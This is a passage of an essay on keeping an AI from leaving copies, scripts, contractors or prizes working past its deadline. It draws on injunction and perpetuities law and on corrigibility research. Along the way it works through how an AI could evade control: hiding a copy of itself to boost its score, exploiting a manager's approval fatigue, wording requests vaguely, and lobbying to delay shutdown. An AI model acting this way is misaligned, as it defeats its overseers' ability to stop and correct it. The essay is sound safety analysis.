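In these examples, somebody at the museum still has to hand over the money. A *self-executing contract*, usually called a smart contract, removes that step. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep jointly, and it can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. It runs only when somebody sends it a message, and the computers on the network then carry out its instructions for a fee. The prize gives the winner a strong reason to send that message. If the AI didn't give anyone the power to change the program,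 the museum can't withdraw the prize.

The museum may still be able to cut off something the program depends on, such as the visitor count, which somebody has to report because a blockchain can't count people in a gallery. Perez describes a similar approach in internet law, where courts often act on whoever controls access for many others. In *Google Spain*, for example, the European Court of Justice required a search engine to remove links from the results for a person's name, even where the original page could lawfully stay up. For an ordinary prize, the bank that holds the money is the equivalent point of control.

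### Offers that expire

The simplest remedy is to have the offer expire with the AI's deadline, but an offer has several dates. There may be a closing date for entries, a date on which the museum counts the results and a date on which it pays. What matters is the latest moment at which a person can still affect what she receives. Write E(o) for that moment in an offer o. The counterpart of the inheritance rule is then

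E(o) ≤ D(c).

| Offer by the museum's AI | Payment | E(o) | Keeps to Friday 18:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 for the most tickets sold by Friday 18:00 | Tuesday | Friday 18:00 | Yes |
| £1,000 for the most visitors on Monday | Tuesday | Monday evening | No |
| The same, but competitors must enter by Friday 18:00 | Tuesday | Monday evening | No |
| £2 for each pupil, until the money runs out | Monthly | When the money runs out | No, unless it runs out by then |

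The prize for ticket sales complies even though the museum pays it four days after the AI stops, because nothing anyone does on Saturday can change who wins. The prize with a Friday closing date for entries does not comply, because it still motivates people all weekend.

Setting the end date in advance is also fairer than withdrawing the offer later. Under American law, someone who has offered a reward to the public can generally revoke it by announcing the revocation as widely as the offer. In *Shuey v. United States* (1875), the government had offered $25,000 for the capture of John Surratt, a suspect in the plot against Abraham Lincoln, and later withdrawn the offer. A man who then helped find Surratt, unaware of the withdrawal, had no right to the reward. Modern contract law better protects people who have already begun the work. A museum that cancelled its prize at 18:00 on Friday might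 therefore owe something to a competitor who had spent the week hiring buses. If the offer had included the Friday limit from the start, she would have planned for it.

Some effects of a prize can continue after it expires. A competitor's posters may stay up and her advertising script may keep running, but she no longer has a reason to replace the posters or repair the script. The museum also loses competitors' help over the weekend before the opening, which may be when it most wants it. If so, a member of staff can offer a second prize, and the museum is then the one deciding to keep people working.

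### Who an injunction binds

Courts have long dealt with a version of Holtman's question about the new club. When an order forbids one person to do something, they have to decide who else may not do it. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction from a US federal court binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only if they have actual notice of it.

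In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court explained that a court order also binds a defendant's helpers because otherwise the defendant could defeat the order by getting them to do what it forbade. But someone acting independently may do exactly the same thing as a helper. In *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930), a court had forbidden a man to infringe a patent, and his former employee later set up his own business and infringed it too. Judge Learned Hand held that the order didn't bind the former employee because he was acting for himself. The patent's owner could sue him separately, but a court can't forbid everyone from doing something in a case between two parties.

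The test therefore depends on a person's relationship to the party and what she knows, not on how closely her work resembles the forbidden work. The employee who phones schools on Saturday under an arrangement with the AI is covered once she knows about the deadline. A colleague who phones the same schools on his own initiative isn't covered, and neither are strangers who compete for the prize without knowing about the deadline. Some courts have gone further and bound people they can't name. Perez cites *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), in which the English High Court forbade unidentified people to distribute intimate images from a woman's missing phone.

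The analogy is imperfect, because people usually act in concert with someone who is still breaking the order. The museum's AI stops on time and breaks nothing on Saturday. The museum would have to extend the test to cover concerted action that the AI arranged before its deadline and others carry out afterwards.

Perez includes injunctions among the law's existing powers to stop things, but doesn't discuss Rule 65(d) or successor companies, or apply injunctions to work that an AI has delegated. Perez comes closest in pointing out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. Perez also warns that the party a court can bind may not be the one that holds the thing in question. In the museum case, a court could bind the museum, but the promotion company held the mailing list.

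Two of Perez's cases bear on how to word a rule about successors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a court blocked it with an injunction. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The trial court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. An order against "the copy that the AI started on Thursday" would likewise not cover another copy that the AI started on Friday.

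The opposite approach is to enforce the purpose of an order. In *Epic v. Apple*, an injunction required Apple to let app developers link to outside payment methods. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. The trial court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text doesn't address what the company did. An AI that left a prize instead of a copy of itself would raise much the same question.

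### When a successor company is bound

Companies raise the problem directly, since the owners of a company under an order can close it and open another. In *Regal Knitwear*, the labour board's order covered the company's "successors and assigns". The Supreme Court held that these words didn't by themselves make anyone liable. Whether a new company was bound depended on its relations with the old one and how it behaved, for instance whether the old company was using it to evade the order.

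A buyer can also be bound by an order against the seller even if the two did not scheme to evade it. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the labour board had ordered a soft-drink bottler to take back a driver it had unlawfully dismissed, and the bottler then sold its business. The Supreme Court held that the board could require the buyer to reinstate the driver and share liability for his lost pay, because the buyer knew about the case and had continued the business without interruption or much change. The buyer's good faith was no defence. The Court added that a buyer who knows of such a liability can allow for it in the price.

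A dispute among members of the Bahá'í religion resembles the hobby club more closely. In 1966 a federal court barred a breakaway group from using certain names and symbols of the main American organisation. That group later dissolved, and believers with similar doctrines formed new groups. The main organisation tried to enforce the old injunction against the new groups, but an appeals court held in 2010 that it didn't bind them. Sharing the earlier group's beliefs didn't make them its successors, and their legal connection to it wasn't close enough.

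These cases suggest answers for the promotion company. If its staff buy the business on Friday evening, knowing about the deadline, and work through the weekend with the same client list, the deadline still applies to the business. If they have come to like the work and leave to set up a new firm with their own money, they are free to do so, as the members of Holtman's club would be. A new firm that starts with the AI's plan and one of its clients is harder to classify. A judge would weigh the whole relationship, which is reasonable afterwards but gives an AI little guidance beforehand.

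### The rule against perpetuities

Wealthy people have often tried to control their property after death, and in the seventeenth century English judges developed a limit on this, the *rule against perpetuities*. In its classic form, the rule makes a future right to property void unless it is certain, when the right is created, that it will either take hold or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive at that time. A parent can leave a house to a living daughter for her lifetime and then to those of her children who reach 21, but can't tie it up for descendants who may be born two centuries later.

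In its classic form, the test depends on what could happen, however unlikely. Suppose somebody leaves £100,000 to the first person who brings a million visitors to the museum in a single year. Someone may well do it next year, but it could take three hundred years, so the gift is void from the start. The inheritance rule treats a successor with no end date in the same way.

Nobody applying this test has to decide whether the arrangement is an agent or whether its maker caused what people later do for the money. But it covers only rights to property, so it doesn't apply to advice or orders. Charities can last forever, and a fund for a museum prize might well count as one. A company that owns its property outright isn't normally affected either. Many American states have abolished the rule or greatly lengthened the period it allows, partly to attract wealthy families' trusts, and English law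 now allows 125 years for most new trusts.

The periods also differ greatly because the rules have different purposes. The law lets the dead control property for roughly a lifetime plus 21 years, as a compromise between their wishes and the freedom of the living. The inheritance rule allows no time after the deadline. But the museum can still use the law's method without its period, by judging each fund and offer on the day the AI sets it up. It would then reject an open-ended prize on Wednesday, before anyone had started working to win it.

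## Rules that avoid defining a successor

The museum could try to do without a definition, as judges do when they apply the rule against perpetuities. It could limit how much its AI changes the world, rely on what the AI has reason to do, require a person's approval for anything that acts after Friday, or make everything the AI arranges depend on resources that expire when the AI does.

### Limiting effects as a whole

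In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Rubi Hudson (2024) argues that corrigibility should mean only that an AI doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals, whereas the 2015 conditions also covered any new agents the AI builds. Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to create an agent that resisted shutdown. But it would be about as bad for the AI to steer an asteroid into the Earth or start a nuclear war, and nobody thinks the definition of corrigibility needs to rule those out. On this view, all three are failures of *safe exploration*, the problem of getting an AI to act without causing irreversible harm.

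The argument depends on what a designer can express by ranking possible end states of the world. A ranking can favour states that resemble the starting state or can easily be returned to it. An AI with such a goal has a reason to avoid both nuclear war and the release of an agent that nobody can stop. But a ranking can't easily express a willingness to be shut down, because the AI can usually reach a better state by carrying on. Hudson therefore wants corrigibility research to concentrate on shutdown. Utility indifference would then look better too, since a main reason for rejecting it was that it failed to make an AI build obedient machinery. Hudson concedes that utility indifference has other faults and that nobody has a ready solution to safe exploration.

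Earlier impact measures limited an AI's own power and so missed the power of its subagents. The proposal avoids this weakness because it measures effects on the world, such as a change in an asteroid's path, which are the same whichever agent causes them.

A limit on irreversible harm is hard to use for enforcing a deadline, because the effects it would need to prevent can be small. A copy of the museum's AI that spends the weekend writing to newspapers does nothing irreversible, and the museum can delete it on Monday. The limit therefore permits the copy, and usually the script, the employee's calls and the prize as well. To forbid the copy, the limit would have to rule out effects as small as a few newspaper articles, but it would then also rule out the larger effect the museum wants, which is more visitors on Monday. Of the AI's creations, the promotion company is the most likely to break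 the limit, because its contracts may be hard to undo.

Ranking end states also ignores how the world reached them. In the discussion of the essay, Hudson also classed manipulation as a safe exploration problem, and a reader asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The same problem arises with deadlines. Suppose the advertising script buys an advertisement on Saturday morning, or an employee reads the AI's plan that day, decides it's good and buys the same advertisement. By Monday the museum is in nearly the same state either way, but only the script continued the AI's work without a person's authorisation.

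Hudson answered that a designer could rank whole histories and put those with manipulation at the bottom, but would then have to specify every kind of manipulation a very capable AI might think of. To enforce a deadline this way, the designer would have to specify every way the AI's work might continue after it, which amounts to defining a successor.

The reader replied that an AI can learn to care about history without such a list. A robot can learn to do backflips if its trainers reward each one, even though no single moment shows how many it has done. Hudson pointed out that the robot learns only some kinds of backflip, whereas a ban on manipulation has to cover every kind of manipulation. Similarly, an AI that learned in training not to leave copies or scripts behind might still leave a prize.

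Hudson's later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, leaves new agents out of its basic definition of corrigibility. Its method lets the AI reject changes to its goal without any loss. The reward for each action is what the AI would expect to achieve by taking that action and rejecting changes, plus a small bonus if it doesn't reject them. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 if it works normally and rejects changes, 95 if it first spends some effort on disconnecting its off-switch, and 60 if it works normally and accepts changes. Under the new reward, working normally and accepting changes is worth 100 plus the bonus, which is more than any alternative.

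Such an AI might still create agents that resist changes, because agents that nobody can redirect may take fewer resources to build or be more useful. Hudson deals with the second reason by letting each agent reject changes to its descendants' goals as freely as changes to its own. Hudson deals with both by adding a penalty larger than anything the AI could gain from creating a resistant agent. Leaving new agents out of the definition of corrigibility therefore only postpones the problem of identifying them, since Hudson acknowledges that anyone using this penalty in practice would have to define when an AI creates a new agent and which actions do so. The more useful the forbidden agents are, the more the AI would give up to avoid the penalty "on a technicality".

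### Relying on the AI's incentives

Holtman expects capable AIs to choose sub-agents they can stop or redirect, even when that control takes extra resources, because they can't predict which sub-goals they will have later.

Suppose a helper that writes to schools is worth 100 to the museum's AI if the plan stays the same and nothing if it changes. A version that the AI can redirect costs 2 more and is worth 98 in both cases. If the plan changes with probability p, the AI prefers the controllable version when

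98 > 100(1 − p),

which means when p is above 2%. On Monday morning, with the whole week ahead, p may well be higher than that. At 17:59 on Friday, the AI has one minute left in which it could redirect anything, so for its purposes p is practically zero.

The incentive therefore disappears just before the deadline, even for an AI that cares a lot about Monday's visitors. Such an AI may prefer a helper that nobody can control, because the museum's staff might use that control to stop the helper. Holtman's factory doesn't have this difficulty because the main agent keeps running after people press the button, so it can pass the stop signal on.

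An AI that is indifferent to everything after its deadline also has no reason to give anything up for control over the weekend, like the factory agent that planned as if nobody would ever press the button. Holtman also tried applying only 90% of the correction that makes the agent plan this way. The agent then took some account of what would happen after the button press, so it chose a second assembly line that it could stop, but it also began lobbying to delay the press. Similarly, giving the museum's AI a small stake in what happens after Friday would give it a reason to tidy up, but also a small reason to get its deadline moved.

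Price incentives may work better. Holtman suggests that if buying components on the open market is the easiest way to build a sub-agent, society could make sure that components with a stop function are always the cheapest. An indifferent AI would then choose them, however small the saving. A small incentive also determined the agent's behavior in another of the factory simulations, where it could press or disable its own stop button and this changed the number of cars it made on that turn. The agent left the button alone if using either option lowered production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and either pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%.

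The museum could get the same effect with a default that ends every scheduled task at 18:00 on Friday unless the AI takes an extra step to extend it. An AI that left its advertising script open-ended to save a minute would then save that minute by keeping the default end date. The default wouldn't stop an AI that wanted more visitors on Monday, since it could get a weekend of advertising with one extra step. A market in components also has no effect on an AI that copies its own files, or on a prize, which needs no components.

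### Would the AI hide what it made?

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes neutral AIs, which won't give up anything to delay shutdown. He attributes this behaviour to incomplete preferences. Such an AI may prefer one course of events to another if both last equally long before shutdown, but it has no preference between courses of different lengths.

Someone who has no preference among five flavours of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one. For an AI, Thornley gives an example with paperclips:

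| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 1.8 paperclips, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. A neutral AI compares the two options separately for each length of time before shutdown. It gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown whether shutdown comes early or late, so it doesn't resist.

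Thornley's inference that neutral AIs won't use resources to hide their subagents seems right for an AI that is indifferent to what happens after its deadline, because it gains nothing if its copy survives the weekend. But it won't take the time to report the copy either, and the copy may be hard to find simply because the AI started it on a computer that nobody checks. Thornley discusses a similar accident, in which an AI builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient place. The remedy there is to have several ways of shutting the AI down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. The museum could keep an automatic record of everything its AI starts.

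The inference is much weaker for an AI that has to stop on Friday but is scored by Monday's visitors. Suppose a copy would bring in 200 extra visitors if it ran all weekend. If the AI starts it openly, there is a 90% chance that the staff delete it at once, so the AI can expect 20 extra visitors. Hiding the copy takes time that would otherwise have brought in 5 visitors, but it cuts the chance of discovery to 10%. The AI can then expect

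0.9 × 200 − 5 = 175.

The AI stops at 18:00 whether or not it hides the copy, so both runs are the same length, and neutrality doesn't prevent it from giving something up to hide the copy. Thornley's paperclip examples avoid this problem by counting only what the AI makes before shutdown. The museum could count the copy's running time as part of the AI's own, so that hiding the copy would count as giving something up for a longer run. But then someone would have to decide which programs are part of the AI.

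Neutrality may also make an AI less useful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two moves to five. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer game. The museum might welcome neutrality about the deadline, since extending it should be the museum's decision. But a neutral AI running on a laptop also wouldn't spend a minute plugging the laptop in when the battery ran low on Wednesday.

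Hudson objects that a neutral AI's choices can depend heavily on very unlikely events. In the full version of Thornley's theory, the AI adds up how well it expects to do for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the museum will extend the deadline by a month. One plan sells 100 tickets with or without the extension, while another sells 60 without it and 150 with it. The AI compares 100 + 100 with 60 + 150 and picks the second plan, even though that plan would sell only about 61 tickets on average. Thornley describes a way to set in training how much each length counts, so the museum could correct this if it knew the odds.

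### Approval before anything acts later

Under an approval rule, the AI may not make or commission anything that will act after its deadline unless a person approves it. If a manager approves the weekend script, for example, the museum has decided to run it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already requires explicit authorisation for spawning sub-agents, and this rule would extend the requirement to scripts, contractors and prizes. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a script is an agent, because the AI can ask when in doubt.

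The AI still has to notice that something will act later. An AI indifferent to the weekend may not think about its script's end date, and so may not ask for approval. The museum's computers could catch this by holding every task that runs past 18:00, or has no end date, until somebody approves it. But they couldn't hold a prize the AI announced by email or a request it made by telephone.

The rule also produces a lot of requests, because even a courier who delivers posters on Saturday morning or a newspaper that prints an advertisement on Sunday is acting after the deadline. If the AI sends the manager sixty requests on Friday, she needs two hours to spend two minutes on each. If she has only ten minutes, each gets ten seconds. When nearly all the requests are harmless and look alike, she is likely to start approving them out of habit, an effect known as *approval fatigue*, and she may miss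 one for a copy with no end date. An AI that wanted to get past its deadline could exploit this by sending extra requests or by holding the important one until 17:50.

The museum can reduce the number by exempting routine work such as deliveries and single purchases. But somebody then has to define the exemptions, and the AI can plan around them. For instance, it could buy a month's publicity from an outside firm in a single purchase.

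Vague requests cause a different problem. If the AI asks, "May I arrange cover for the weekend?" and the manager says yes, she may be thinking of a colleague who will answer the phone, while the AI starts a copy of itself. It is then as unclear whether she approved the copy as whether it was a successor. The museum could require every request to state what will act, which money and accounts it will use, when it will stop and who can stop it sooner. The manager could then judge a copy, a script and a contractor in the same way, but these answers would help her less with the promotion company or the prize, because she can't foresee what the company's staff or the competitors will decide to do.

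In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, one reader proposed an AI that works out what a person means and checks with her when her meaning isn't clear. Such an AI would ask the manager what she meant by "cover". Hudson replied that the AI could still gain by influencing its instructions if its goal were slightly wrong. The museum's AI has a similar opportunity because it writes the requests. If it is scored by Monday's visitors, it does better with wording that gets a yes, which is one reason for the museum to set the questions itself.

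The approval rule gives odd results when applied to the employee. The AI needs approval to ask her to make one call on Saturday, but not to tell her that schools book more often after a second call, because telling her this doesn't commission any work. She may still phone schools all weekend as a result.

### Resources that expire with the AI

A chain of expiring permissions limits what software can do, and the museum could apply similar limits to everything its AI arranges. Helpers, contractors and prizes could draw only on money, accounts, computers and permissions that expire at the AI's deadline. The rule correctly does not restrict the posters, because a poster needs none of these resources once somebody has put it up.

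Holtman describes a stop button that could make such a rule easier to enforce. A remote centre run by people keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to keep pursuing its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent's software treats this as a press of the button. The agent doesn't know the key that signs the messages, so it would have to break the encryption or steal the key to forge them. Good security can make both very difficult.

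The museum could send a similar message every ten minutes, each valid for ten minutes, with the last one at 17:50 on Friday. Its payment card, computers and mailing system would reject any request from the AI or its helpers without a valid message. All the helpers would lose access by 18:00, including any that the museum didn't know about. If the museum wanted to end the work on Thursday, it would stop sending messages then.

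The rule has a gap wherever somebody else supplies the resources:

- A stranger lets the copy run on his own server.
- An employee downloads the trained model and runs it at home.
- The employee who calls schools uses her own phone and is paid by the museum anyway.
- The promotion company sells £800 worth of guided tours on Thursday and spends the money on Saturday.
- A local hotel pays for the prize.

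The museum could extend the rule to everything other people supply because of the AI. It would then have to work out whether the hotel would have sponsored a prize anyway, which brings back the but-for test and its problems. It might also have to restrict how people use their own money. A narrower version would forbid the AI to accept anything from outsiders except through the museum's accounts. The museum would then know about the server if the AI had arranged it before Friday, but the company could still look for new investors on Saturday.

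Outside support isn't always a failure of the rule. If the hotel's owner knows that the AI has stopped and still wants to run a competition, the competition is hers, just as a new club would belong to the members who paid for it. The stranger with the server is more worrying, because he may not know what he is running or that it should have stopped. Like the rule on permissions, this rule misses advertisements the AI has paid for in advance.

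The four proposals have different effects on the six things that the museum's AI might leave running:

| | Limit on effects | The AI's incentives | Prior approval | Expiring resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the AI | Allowed if the museum can delete it later | An indifferent AI won't pay to hide it, but one that wants Monday's visitors may | Needs approval | Stops, unless somebody else supplies a computer |
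| Advertising script | Allowed | An indifferent AI leaves an end date in place if that is the default | Needs approval, but a tired manager may miss it | Runs but can't pay |
| Trained model | Allowed if the museum can delete every copy | No reason to give it a stopping time | Needs approval to run after Friday | Can run on anybody else's computer |
| Employee with instructions | Allowed | No effect | Orders and requests need approval, advice doesn't | Loses the AI's budget but can still phone |
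| Promotion company | Forbidden if its contracts are too hard to undo | No effect, since the AI loses control on Friday anyway | Founding it needs approval, but its staff's later decisions don't | Continues on money it has earned |
| Prize | Allowed | No effect | The offer needs approval, but what competitors do doesn't | Lapses, unless a sponsor pays |
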